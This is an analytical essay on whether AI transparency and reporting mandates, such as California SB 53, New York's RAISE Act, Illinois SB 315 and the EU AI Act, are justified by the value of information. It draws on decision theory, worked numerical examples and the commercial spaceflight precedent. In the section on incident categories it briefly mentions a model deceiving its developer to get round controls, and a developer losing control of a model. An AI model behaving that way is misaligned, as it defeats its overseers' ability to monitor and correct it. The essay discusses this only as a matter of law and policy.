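# Value of information as a justification for transparency and reporting mandates on AI developers

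## What the laws require and the two reasons given for them

Reporting laws require AI developers to publish information about the most capable general-purpose AI models and the dangers they may pose, or to report it to authorities. The European Union enacted such requirements in 2024, California in 2025, and New York (in final form) and Illinois in 2026. Supporters give two reasons for them. The first is that legislators and regulators know too little about these models to regulate them well, and will write better rules later if companies have to reveal what they know now. The second is that companies will do more safety work if they have to show it, whatever legislators do next.

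The first reason is the value of information, which in decision theory means the expected gain from deciding after learning something rather than before. It appeals to legislatures that cannot agree on safety standards, because people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree that they want to know more. It is less clear whether this reason alone can justify the burden of these laws, and much depends on who files what, with whom, and how soon.

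### Who reports what

The companies in question are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. The American definitions come from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The enacted text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally set a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, but amendments of March 2026 replaced that with California's language, according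 to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank.

Five kinds of document recur across the laws. A framework is a standing document that describes how the developer looks for catastrophic risks and responds to them. SB 53 lists ten topics for the framework, including the capability thresholds the developer uses and the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A transparency report accompanies each new model. It includes evaluation results, the outcomes of tests for dangerous capabilities, though under SB 53 the public sees only a summary of them. A periodic internal risk summary covers models that the developer uses in-house, possibly well before any customer sees them. The developer files an incident report after something has gone wrong.

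CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison that runs to June 2026, finds that governments roughly agree on the outline of transparency and reporting rules but disagree on definitions and scope. The three American laws are similar. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives the full text of New York's law. For Illinois, Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a law firm summary, gives the dates, and Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) gives the recipients and deadlines. The Illinois penalties come from a vendor's summary, Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, and the Daily Herald reported the same $3 million ceiling before the governor signed. The European regime consists of the binding AI Act and a Code of Practice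 that developers may sign as a way of showing that they comply.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, many duties from 2028 | August 2025 for general-purpose models |
| Who must comply | Developers training above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500m revenue | As in California | Frontier developers; most duties fall on those above $500m revenue | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
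| What they publish | Framework, reviewed yearly; transparency report with each new model | As in California | As in California, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed |
| What they file | Internal risk summary, by default every three months, with the Office of Emergency Services | The same, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services; ownership and contact details every two years | Regular internal risk summaries, with the state emergency management agency | Full framework and model report, with the European Commission's AI Office |
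| Incident deadline | 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, to the new office; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours, to the emergency agency and the Attorney General; 24 hours if imminent | "Without undue delay", to the AI Office; 2 to 15 days under the Code, by severity |
| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |

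The fines differ more than anything else in the table. For a company just over California's revenue threshold, the largest fine for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue. The California and New York penalty clauses apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but they face no fine under either clause if they fail to do so.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require that harm has already happened: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with model weights, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. A catastrophic risk is the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an unsupervised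 cyberattack. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its own developer to get round controls, outside a test built to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A near miss that hurt nobody and involved no deception falls outside all four. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of SB 53 with the EU AI Act that found no duty to report near misses and no means of adding up related incidents that each fall below the threshold. The comparison also found no direct European counterpart to California's incident categories. The incident duty in Article 55 of the EU AI Act depends on a single definition, whose reach the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* describes as legally uncertain.

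### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature first passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, to write and follow a safety protocol before training began, and to hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a working group, whose June 2025 report put evidence-building and standard disclosures ahead of prescriptive controls, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' summary, *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

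Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, then expanded an existing bill, SB 53, in what he presented as an effort to "boost transparency", a phrase quoted in MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The California State Assembly's *SB53 APCP Analysis September 2025* (2025) reports that the bill was narrowed further to meet its opponents' concerns, losing a requirement for independent audits from 2030. The Assembly committee described the result as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

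New York's law changed in a similar way. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models posing certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), but the final text does not. It does forbid large developers to operate in the state without a current disclosure statement, but that statement covers ownership, addresses and contacts, not risk. Illinois has moved partway back in the other direction by requiring audits, which GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes as the third part of what looks like a coordinated set.

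SB 53 requires more than disclosure. A large developer has to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The developer chooses its own safety measures, but the Attorney General can seek a penalty if it breaks the commitments it made. The penalties also cover materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. These clauses matter for the value-of-information argument because their effect on safety doesn't depend on later legislation.

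### The two justifications

The informational justification for a reporting duty is that the reports help legislatures and regulators make better rules later, and that this benefit is worth the duty's cost. To isolate this justification, we can assume that the reports change what rule-makers do but not what developers, customers or investors do. The justification succeeds if the expected improvement in the rules exceeds the cost of the duty. Removing a needless restriction counts as an improvement just as much as adding a needed one.

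The direct justification is that the duty is worth its cost because it lowers risk even if no later rule follows. One can test this separately by assuming that policymakers change no rules after the duty takes effect, while everyone else can still respond to it. A duty might pass both the direct and informational tests, or neither. Even if it fails each test alone, its combined benefits might still justify its cost, so a weak informational case doesn't prove that a duty is a bad idea.

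Suppose a regulator reads two years of incident reports, notices that most of them involve models with unsupervised access to the internet, and writes a rule about such access. Under the informational justification, the reporting duty is valuable because the reports changed a public decision. Its benefit is whatever the new rule achieves over the rule the regulator would otherwise have written, or over having no rule at all.

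Suppose a hospital reads two published frameworks and moves its business to the more careful developer. Here too, information has improved a decision, in this case a private one, and a decision theorist could calculate its value in the same way. But the hospital would have switched even if the rules could never change. If the switch lowers risk, either because the hospital now uses a safer model or because the developer that lost the contract improves its practices, that reduction counts towards the direct justification.

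The case of a developer that fixes a flaw to avoid having to describe it resembles the regulator's case even less. This mechanism works without anyone opening the report, as long as the developer expects that somebody might. But if companies repair whatever they would be embarrassed to write down, their reports will describe the repaired models, and a regulator may learn little about how such models behave without the repair. That is good for safety in the short run, but it makes it harder to decide whether the repair should be compulsory.

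Emergency notification is harder to classify. When a developer warns the police within 24 hours of an imminent danger to life, an official acts quickly on the information. But the benefit doesn't depend on any change to the rules, so it belongs with the direct justification. Cases of this kind probably account for much of the common-sense appeal of incident reporting, but they don't support the informational argument.

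The statutes mix the two reasons. SB 53's findings give informational reasons when they mention alerting policymakers to serious risks and say that "additional legislation may be needed" if smaller developers' models become dangerous. They also say that transparency can advance accountability, competition and public trust, which are mostly direct benefits. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, mixes the two reasons in its opening points as well. It calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow, then says that transparency can hold developers to their safety commitments. Calling it a starting point suggests that further steps will follow, whereas holding developers to their commitments is worthwhile even if none do.

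### What depends on the choice

A legislature that wants the information for its own use should ask for failed tests, near misses, inconclusive results, and methods detailed enough to compare developers, since these could change its mind. If it wants safer conduct now, it should ask for commitments plain enough for customers to understand and for an attorney general to enforce. SB 53's framework duty fits this second purpose rather well, but its incident duty fits the first poorly because it mostly leaves out near misses.

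The choice also determines who should receive the reports. Confidential filing is compatible with the informational case as long as the people who write the rules can read the file, but it gives the hospital in the example no information to act on. California exempts incident reports and internal risk summaries from its public records law. Its Office of Emergency Services reviews the incident reports, but it can make regulations under the act only to recognise equivalent federal requirements. The Legislature, which has broader powers, receives a yearly summary of anonymised and aggregated information, although the office or the Attorney General may choose to pass on the reports themselves. In New York, the reports go directly to an office that can adopt rules to implement the act and may consider further reporting requirements. From 2028, that office must also send the governor and legislative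 leaders a yearly report with any updates to the law that it recommends. Illinois also asks its agency for recommended updates, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

Elsewhere, too, the body that reads the reports is commonly not the one that makes the rules. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, including the EU, almost every body that evaluates models lacks the power to act on what it finds. Its findings can still have informational value, but only if someone else takes them into account.

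The two justifications also require different evidence of success, and the number of reports filed is evidence for neither. Evidence for the informational justification would be a rule that someone wrote, changed or knowingly left alone because of what the reports contained. Evidence for the direct one would be a change in developers' practices or in the rate of harm. Because catastrophes are rare, ten years without one would be only weak evidence that the duty was making developers more careful, and would not show whether any official had learned anything useful.

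Last, the two reasons differ on when a duty should lapse. A duty meant to inform a decision is no longer needed once further reports could not change that decision, while a duty meant to keep developers careful should last as long as it has that effect. California's law has no sunset for its yearly incident digest. *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the state's schedule, lists due dates into the late 2030s and no end date. This is easy to defend on direct grounds. Defending it on informational grounds also requires assuming that AI will keep changing fast enough to make old reports out of date, which is plausible today but much less certain for 2038.

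## How decision theory puts a value on information

Decision theory can assign a value to a report before anyone has written it. That value is zero if the decision would be the same whatever the report contained.

Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, gave this idea its standard form. They had practical choices in mind, such as that of a clinic director who must decide whether to adopt a new drug and can try it on more patients first. Ronald Howard's 1966 article "Information Value Theory" contrasted the approach with Claude Shannon's information theory, which measures how much a message reduces uncertainty. Howard argued that this measure can't determine what the message is worth, because its worth also depends on what is at stake. A regulator might learn a great deal about a model's architecture and still have no better idea whether to restrict the model.

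### The three formulas

Suppose a decision-maker has to choose an action, a, without knowing the state of the world, θ. Her prior is the set of probabilities she assigns to the possible states, and her utility, u(a, θ), measures how good each action would be in each state. Her best choice for now is the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of u weighted by those probabilities.

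The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is what she would gain on average from learning the true state before choosing:

EVPI = E[ maxₐ u(a, θ) ] − maxₐ E[ u(a, θ) ]

In the first term she learns the state and then picks the best action for it. The E averages the results over all the states, because she doesn't know in advance which one she will learn. In the second term she picks a single action for every state. Raiffa and Schlaifer show that the difference equals her expected "opportunity loss", the average amount by which today's choice falls short of the choice she would make with hindsight. No report can be worth more than the mistakes it might prevent, so EVPI is an upper limit on a report's value. Raiffa and Schlaifer advise calculating it first, because it is much easier to calculate than the value of a real study, and a study that costs more than the EVPI isn't worth buying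 however good it is.

Real tests and reports are imperfect. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) covers these, with z standing for whatever signal the report gives:

EVSI = E[ maxₐ E( u(a, θ) | z ) ] − maxₐ E[ u(a, θ) ]

For each signal she might receive, the decision-maker works out what she would then believe, which action would be best, and what payoff she would expect from it. The outer E averages these payoffs, weighting each by the probability of its signal. She does this before the report exists, so she is forecasting her own choices.

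The expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS), which Raiffa and Schlaifer called the expected net gain of sampling, takes off the price:

ENBS = EVSI − expected cost of obtaining the information

The subtraction only makes sense if both quantities are in the same unit and each extra unit matters equally across the whole range. The second condition is approximately true for a rich country weighing a few billion dollars.

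### A regulator's choice, worked through

In this example with invented numbers, a regulator must decide whether to impose a strict rule on frontier models. The rule costs $10 billion whatever happens. If the risk turns out to be high, the rule cuts the loss from $60 billion to $10 billion.

| | Risk is high (probability 0.1) | Risk is low (probability 0.9) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 60 | 0 | 6 |
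| Strict rule | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 | 11 |

Without further information, the regulator should leave the models alone, because the expected loss is 6 rather than 11. This choice is wrong with probability 0.1, and when it is wrong the loss is 60 instead of 20, a difference of 40. The EVPI is therefore 0.1 × 40 = 4. The formula gives the same answer. A regulator who was sure to learn the truth would lose 20 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, so the expected loss would be 2, which is 4 less than 6.

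Now suppose a reporting duty would produce a report that flags 80% of high-risk cases and wrongly flags 20% of low-risk ones. Out of 100 cases, 10 are high-risk and 90 are low-risk, so the regulator would see 8 correct flags and 18 false ones. A flag raises the probability of high risk from 10% to 8 in 26, or about 31%. At that probability the expected cost is 18.5 without the rule and 13.1 with it, so she imposes the rule. Without a flag, the probability drops to about 3% and she doesn't impose it.

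Each correct flag saves 40 and each false one wastes 10. Over the 100 situations, that comes to 320 saved and 180 wasted, a net gain of 140, so the EVSI is 1.4 per situation. A report that is right 80% of the time is thus worth only about a third as much as perfect information. If the duty costs developers and the state a combined 0.3 per situation, its ENBS is 1.1. Judged only on the value of its information, the duty would be worth having at any cost below 1.4 per situation.

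The value is sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If that rate rose from 20% to 50%, the regulator would see 45 false flags for every 8 correct ones. A flag would then mean a 15% chance of high risk, at which the expected cost is 9.1 without the rule and 11.5 with it. She would not impose the rule whether or not she saw a flag, so the EVSI would be 0. A flag would still raise her estimate of the probability of high risk by half, but not enough to change her decision. The EVSI already falls to 0 at a false-alarm rate of about 36%.

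### The action threshold

How much is enough depends on the action threshold, the probability of high risk at which the regulator switches from one action to the other. If p is that probability, the expected loss is 60p without the rule and 10 + 10p with it. The two are equal when p is 0.2, so the threshold is 0.2.

Information is worth most, with an EVPI of 8, to a regulator who starts exactly at the threshold, because she is least sure which choice is right. Its value falls on either side. A report is useful below the threshold because it might reveal that a rule is needed, and above it because it might let her drop a rule she would otherwise impose.

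| Prior probability of high risk | Best choice without a report | EVPI | EVSI of the 80%/20% report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | No rule | 0.8 | 0 |
| 10% | No rule | 4 | 1.4 |
| 20% | Either | 8 | 4.8 |
| 30% | Strict rule | 7 | 3.2 |
| 60% | Strict rule | 4 | 0 |

The report has no value to anyone whose prior is below about 6% or above 50%. This weakens the argument that people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree that they want to know more. A legislator who puts the risk at 2% and one who puts it at 60% should both value this report at zero as a guide to their own votes, because neither would vote differently after reading it. Only the undecided have a reason to want it. For very small priors, the EVPI is also hard to calculate because it multiplies a tiny probability by a loss that may be enormous, and neither is easy to estimate.

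Raiffa and Schlaifer stressed that where one can sample only once, or each round is expensive, the decision whether to sample at all "must always depend critically on the prior distribution". The prior often matters less after a large sample has come in, when people who started from quite different priors often make the same choice. A decision-maker can't avoid this dependence by claiming to have no opinion, since a prior that looks vague on one scale is definite on another. For example, a regulator who treats every incident rate within some range as equally likely is assuming that some average times between incidents are more likely than others.

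### Time and the power to act

The calculations so far assume that the report arrives before any costs have built up. Suppose instead that the costs of the rule and the losses from high risk both accrue evenly over some period, and the report arrives one fifth of the way through. Until then, the regulator goes without a rule, as she would if no report were coming. The report can improve only the remaining four fifths, so the EVSI of the original report falls from 1.4 to 1.12. It would be 0.7 if the report arrived halfway through and zero if it arrived at the end. The US Environmental Protection Agency has a formal measure of the value of delayed information.

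The EVSI also falls when the people who read a report can't write the rule. If officials pass every flag to a legislature that acts on only half of them, for reasons unrelated to the risk, the EVSI halves to 0.7, or to 0.56 with the delay included. California's Office of Emergency Services is in roughly this position, since it receives incident reports but cannot write safety rules based on them.

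A report has informational value only if the decision is still open, at least one possible signal could change it, whoever would change it has the power to do so, and there is time left for the change to matter. Even an excellent report about a model that nobody uses any more is worth nothing on this measure, unless it also bears on the next model. If a rule would be hard to undo, the regulator also has to consider option value, which is the value of keeping the choice open until she knows more.

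### Why free information can't hurt a lone decision-maker

In all these variations the EVSI was sometimes zero but never negative. The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that free information can't lower expected utility for any single decision-maker who maximises it. The regulator could make the same choice whatever the report contains and do exactly as well as she would have without it, so choosing the best action for each signal must do at least as well. It does strictly better if some signal that could arrive would make a different action better than the one she would have chosen without the report. In the formula for EVSI, this follows because an average of maximums can't be smaller than the maximum of the averages.

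According to Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Frank Ramsey anticipated Good's result in an unpublished note, and Hosiasson published an early version of the argument in 1931. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, credits Leonard Savage with a 1954 proof and extends the result to evidence that is itself uncertain. That extension is useful here because a regulator who reads a company's report may become more confident of something without becoming sure of it.

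Even for one person, the theorem holds only under certain conditions. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unrestricted claim "clearly false" and discusses the proof's assumptions. Obtaining the information must take no money, time or other resources, and must not affect the things that determine whether each action succeeds. The decision-maker must also revise her beliefs by the rules of probability.

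The hardest requirement for reporting duties to meet may be that the regulator knows how reliable the report is. Good's theorem is about what she expects by her own probabilities, which can be wrong. If she believes the false-alarm rate is 20% when it is 50%, she will act on every flag. Over 100 situations, 8 correct flags save 320 and 45 false ones waste 450, so the report leaves her worse off by an average of 1.3 per situation than if she had never seen it.

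A developer that chooses which results to publish can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose a regulator has a prior of 30% and would impose the rule without a report. The developer sends her a clean report whatever it finds, and she mistakes it for the 80%/20% kind. She drops the rule, which saves 10 with probability 0.7 and loses 40 with probability 0.3, an average loss of 5. Before seeing the report, she had expected an average gain of 3.2 from it. If she had known it would be clean regardless, she would have ignored it and lost nothing.

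### Comparing one report with another

Good's theorem compares some information with none. In the early 1950s, the mathematician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is better than another for everybody. One source is a "garbling" of another if a person could reproduce its signals by adding random noise to the other's signals, without looking at the world again. Blackwell proved that every expected-utility maximiser, whatever her prior and whatever she is deciding, does at least as well with the original as with the garbled version. He also proved the converse, that if everyone does at least as well with one source as with another, the second must be a garbling of the first.

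The report with 50% false alarms is a garbling of the one with 20%, because randomly deleting a tenth of the better report's flags and adding flags to 40% of the cases it left unflagged would produce the worse one. Nobody should therefore prefer the report with 50% false alarms.

A summary is also a garbling of the documents it summarises. By Blackwell's theorem, the yearly digest that California's Legislature receives can't be worth more to it than the incident reports, leaving aside the time they take to read. Raiffa and Schlaifer thought it "completely intolerable" for scientists to report an experiment so that readers can't recover the figures they need to reach their own conclusions. One of their targets was the bare statement that a result was or wasn't statistically significant. The person writing the report doesn't know the reader's prior or what the reader has to decide. A developer's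 statement that its model passed a safety test has the same defect if it leaves out the score and the pass mark.

Often, though, neither source is a garbling of the other, and then Blackwell's theorem doesn't rank them. Consider a new report that flags only half of high-risk cases but just 2% of low-risk ones. For a regulator with a prior of 10%, it is worth 1.8, compared with 1.4 for the 80%/20% report. For a regulator with a prior of 30%, it is worth only 0.9, compared with 3.2. The first regulator needs a good reason to act, so she benefits more from a low rate of false alarms, while the second needs a good reason to hold back and depends more on a clean report really meaning low risk. A legislature therefore can't tell which of two such reporting formats is more informative until it knows which decision the reports are meant to inform.

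### When several parties react

Good's theorem applies to a single decision-maker. When several people respond to the same news, all of them can end up worse off, even if the news is free and true. For example, suppose one farmer's crop will fail if the summer is wet, another's will fail if it is dry, and the two kinds of summer are equally likely. If the farmers agree today to share whatever grows, both will eat. But if someone publishes a reliable forecast before they agree, the farmer whose crop will survive has no reason to share. The forecast doesn't change the total harvest, but it prevents a deal that would have protected each farmer from an even chance of ruin. If both farmers dislike risk, they would have voted against publishing it.

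This is the Hirshleifer effect. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, argued that a community of risk-averse traders would pay an expert to keep quiet until they had finished trading. Good's proof fails here because it assumes the old options stay open. A farmer can ignore the forecast and still lose a partner who has read it.

Hirshleifer's result is strongest when people can do nothing useful with the news except trade on it. If the farmers could still plant a different crop, the gain from better planting would have to be weighed against the insurance they lose. Similarly, a report on an AI model can lead to a better rule, so Hirshleifer's result doesn't show that reporting duties are harmful. But the value of a public report also depends on what everyone else does with it. If publishing a description of a model's weaknesses adds 1.5 to the expected losses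 from attacks, the added harm exceeds the gain of 1.4 from the earlier example. Confidential filing avoids much of this problem because it puts the regulator in a position closer to that of the lone decision-maker in Good's theorem.

Hirshleifer also showed that what people will pay for information is a poor guide to its value to society. In his numerical example, identical people each own claims to 200 units of corn in one future state and 80 in another. If one of them privately learns which state is coming, his expected utility rises from 9.54 to 10.21 because he can sell the claims he knows will be worthless to people who don't know. If he speculates with everything he owns, it rises to 10.88. If everybody learns the same thing at once, expected utility stays at 9.54, because there is no more corn than before and no uninformed people to trade with. By the same logic, strong investor demand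 for frontier developers' information wouldn't show that it has any value for policy.

Disagreement can make people overspend on information. In Hirshleifer's example, a horse race costs $100 to run, but knowing which horse is fastest is worth only $5 to society. No single owner expects to win enough to cover the cost, but several owners will willingly split it if each is convinced that his own horse is the fastest.

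Legislators may support reporting duties for a similar reason. If the deciding voter puts the risk at 10% and will follow whatever the earlier 80%/20% report indicates, a colleague who puts the risk at 60% expects the report to be worth 18.4, mostly because she thinks it will lead to a rule she already wants. A sceptic who puts the risk at 2% expects it to do 1.3 of damage through false alarms. If the deciding voter started at 30% and was about to impose the rule, the sceptic would want the report and the worried colleague would not. Both can favour the same reporting duty if she expects no rule without it and the sceptic expects a strict one. That may well describe some of the votes for transparency laws, but it isn't evidence that the reports are worth what they cost.

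## Collecting evidence first, against waiting and against acting now

A legislature that is unsure about AI risk has alternatives to a reporting duty. It can leave developers alone until more is known, or it can set binding safety standards straight away. To prefer reporting on informational grounds, one has to believe something like this:

1. The risks of frontier models are uncertain enough that new evidence could change what a sensible legislature would do.
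2. Developers hold much of that evidence.
3. They will not share enough of it unless the law makes them.
4. Their reports would be accurate enough to tell a dangerous situation from a safe one.
5. People with the power to change the rules would respond to the reports in time.
6. The duty costs little compared with the expected improvement in the rules.

The argument can fail even if none of these is plainly false, because small shortfalls multiply together. In the earlier example, delay and a half-responsive legislature cut the value of the 80%/20% report from $1.4 billion to $0.56 billion. A one-in-three chance that the same facts would have come out anyway lowers it to about $0.37 billion, only about $0.07 billion more than the duty's cost of $0.3 billion.

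### Who makes the argument

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom convened a working group on AI policy. Its report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), begins with the "evidence dilemma", a phrase from an international scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Governments that act early on thin evidence may choose useless or unnecessary measures, while those that wait may be unprepared or too late to do anything about the problem. The working group argues for "evidence-generating policy", which includes public disclosure, access for outside researchers and the reporting of adverse events.

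They give the most support to the premises about who holds the evidence and whether developers disclose it without being required to. They say AI companies have the fullest picture of what their models can do. Yet on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores major developers on what they disclose, the average score was 31% for measures to reduce risk and 15% for effects after release. They also argue that sharing the information should be fairly cheap because companies already produce much of it for internal use.

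*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, applies the same reasoning to SB 53. It describes the law's aim as easing the evidence dilemma by producing evidence about AI risks "to inform future policies". This justification is almost purely informational. The California working group is more ambiguous. It calls transparency an "instrumental" goal, but the first end it mentions is accountability, which doesn't require any new rule.

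Some of the companies that would be subject to these mandates agree. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposes a disclosure law for the largest developers that could give policymakers "the evidence they need to determine if further regulation is warranted". Anthropic already published the main documents the law would require, so complying would have taken it little extra work, and it may prefer disclosure to the stricter rules it argues against in the same post. But the post also points out that companies could stop publishing as their models become more powerful, which is a good reason to make disclosure compulsory.

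Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, go further and suggest that reducing uncertainty and disagreement is "arguably the chief task" of frontier AI regulation for now. They conclude that the law should cover companies rather than models. If nobody yet knows which properties make a model dangerous, a duty triggered by one technical property will miss some of the evidence. Their example is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding but almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations, the usual legal threshold. SB 53 partly follows their advice by adding a revenue test but keeps the computing threshold.

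These writers give less reason to think that the reports will be accurate or that anyone will act on them in time. Bommasani and colleagues recognise both problems. They want outsiders to verify companies' claims, and they recommend a concrete plan for analysing disclosures and basing decisions on them. SB 53 falls short of both recommendations because it lacks audits and provides only a yearly digest. Anthropic opposes rigid standards on the grounds that methods of evaluating models go out of date within months. If so, the results probably go out of date nearly as fast, which leaves legislators little time to use them.

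### Waiting, and the value of keeping options open

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research organisation that applies economics to legal policy, argued for waiting, or "strategic forbearance", in comments to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety would still apply to AI, while agencies gathered evidence and held off on detailed new mandates. ICLE argues that regulators who know little about a technology tend to write rules that forbid useful things and miss harmful ones. It considers bad rules harder to get rid of than bad products, because customers can't abandon a rule and must wait for somebody to repeal it. Waiting therefore has an "option value" that regulators lose if they act too soon.

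The economics behind this goes back to 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied decisions that can't be reversed. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area. If development is permanent and the decision-maker expects to learn more about the value of the untouched land, she shouldn't build merely because the expected benefits slightly exceed the expected costs. Leaving the land alone lets her use what she learns later. They called this advantage quasi-option value, and it exists even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often.

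The irreversible option in this reasoning does not have to be regulation. Suppose the regulator from the earlier example faces the same costs, spread evenly over two years, and will learn the true risk at the end of the first year. Her prior is 20%, exactly her action threshold, so if she expected to learn nothing, she would be indifferent between a strict rule and no rule, each with an expected cost of 12. The table shows what happens when she does expect to learn.

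| What she can't undo | Expected cost of a rule now | Expected cost of no rule now | Probability of high risk above which she should impose the rule now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 8 | 20% |
| The rule | 12 | 8 | 33% |
| The harm | 8 | 12 | 11% |
| Both | 12 | 12 | 20% |

If she can't repeal the rule, she still loses 12 by imposing it now, because she is stuck with it whatever she learns. If she waits, she expects to lose 6 in the first year. In the second year she imposes the rule only if the risk is high, which adds an expected loss of 2, for a total of 8. The quasi-option value of waiting is the difference, 4.

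Now suppose she can repeal the rule but the harm is irreversible, so a rule in the second year comes too late to reduce the loss. That might happen if a developer had published the weights of a dangerous model and people had copied them. The quasi-option value is again 4, but it now favours acting now and repealing the rule later if the risk proves low. If she can undo neither the rule nor the harm, her threshold returns to 20% and late information is worth nothing, because she has no decisions left to make.

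ICLE writes of "irreversible regulatory costs", and Bommasani and colleagues write of "potentially irreversible harms". Both can be right, and whether irreversibility favors waiting or acting now depends on which is harder to undo. So far, legislators seem able to change AI rules fairly easily, at least before they take effect. Colorado postponed its law on AI discrimination to June 2026, as ICLE itself notes, and New York rewrote the RAISE Act before developers had to comply with it. Companies can't recover what they have spent on compliance, but the loss of people killed in a catastrophe seems much more permanent.

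ICLE also cites an estimate that a patchwork of state privacy laws would cost American businesses more than $1 trillion over a decade. This is weak evidence about the cost of frontier reporting duties, because privacy laws affect a huge number of firms, while Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American companies at the AI frontier. The three state laws on frontier AI also now share most of their definitions.

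The table also shows how much the case for waiting depends on evidence arriving. With an irreversible rule, waiting costs 8 only because the regulator learns the truth after a year. If she learns nothing, waiting costs 12, the same as acting. ICLE accepts that agencies that wait should actively gather information, and wants them to watch real deployments, including how developers test their systems and what goes wrong in practice. But an agency can't easily learn how a company tests an unreleased model unless the company tells it. So this stronger case for waiting seems to need either a reporting duty or extensive voluntary cooperation.

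### The spaceflight learning period

ICLE's main precedent for successful forbearance is commercial human spaceflight. In 2004 Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from regulating the design or operation of private spacecraft for the safety of the people on board, except after a death, a serious injury or an event that carried a high risk of either. Operators had to tell passengers in writing about the dangers and the vehicle's safety record, and the FAA continued to license launches to protect the public. The law's supporters expected the industry to gain experience during this "learning period", so that the eventual rules would be based on evidence.

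Congress originally set the ban to end in 2012. It then moved the date to 2015, to 2023 and, after shorter extensions, to January 2028. That was the end date as of May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025). By then, a ban meant to last eight years will have lasted about 23. The early extensions were reasonable because, as SpaceNews reported, there had been too few flights to base rules on. GAO, the audit office of Congress, counted only one American commercial space operation with people on board in each of 2019 and 2020, then 12 in 2023.

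Operators volunteered very little safety information in that time. The FAA's *U.S. Department of Transportation Evaluation of Commercial Human Space Flight Activities*, a 2023 report to Congress, says the industry had shown no "appetite" for a voluntary safety reporting system. Companies worried about legal protection for their data, investors' reactions and losing trade secrets. The industry hadn't produced a robust set of voluntary safety standards either, partly because its engineers were busy building vehicles.

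Congress had also ordered an independent assessment, which RAND published as *Assessing the Readiness for Human Commercial Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2023). According to RAND's key findings, reprinted by New Space Economy, the researchers couldn't directly assess individual companies' safety practices because the companies treated much of the information as proprietary. The researchers' interviewees couldn't name clear criteria, based on the available metrics, for ending the ban. The FAA's own indicators of readiness had no measurable targets. Nobody had set what decision theorists call an action threshold, so it is hard to say what evidence would have been enough to stop waiting.

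RAND recommended against extending the learning period further, and the FAA said that it and the industry were ready to start on a new safety framework. But spaceflight operators on the FAA's advisory committee were unanimous that the learning period was "crucial", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations*. Congress extended it in December 2024. Even if the learning period ends in 2028, rules will take longer, since the FAA had estimated about five years from its first formal consultations to a final rule.

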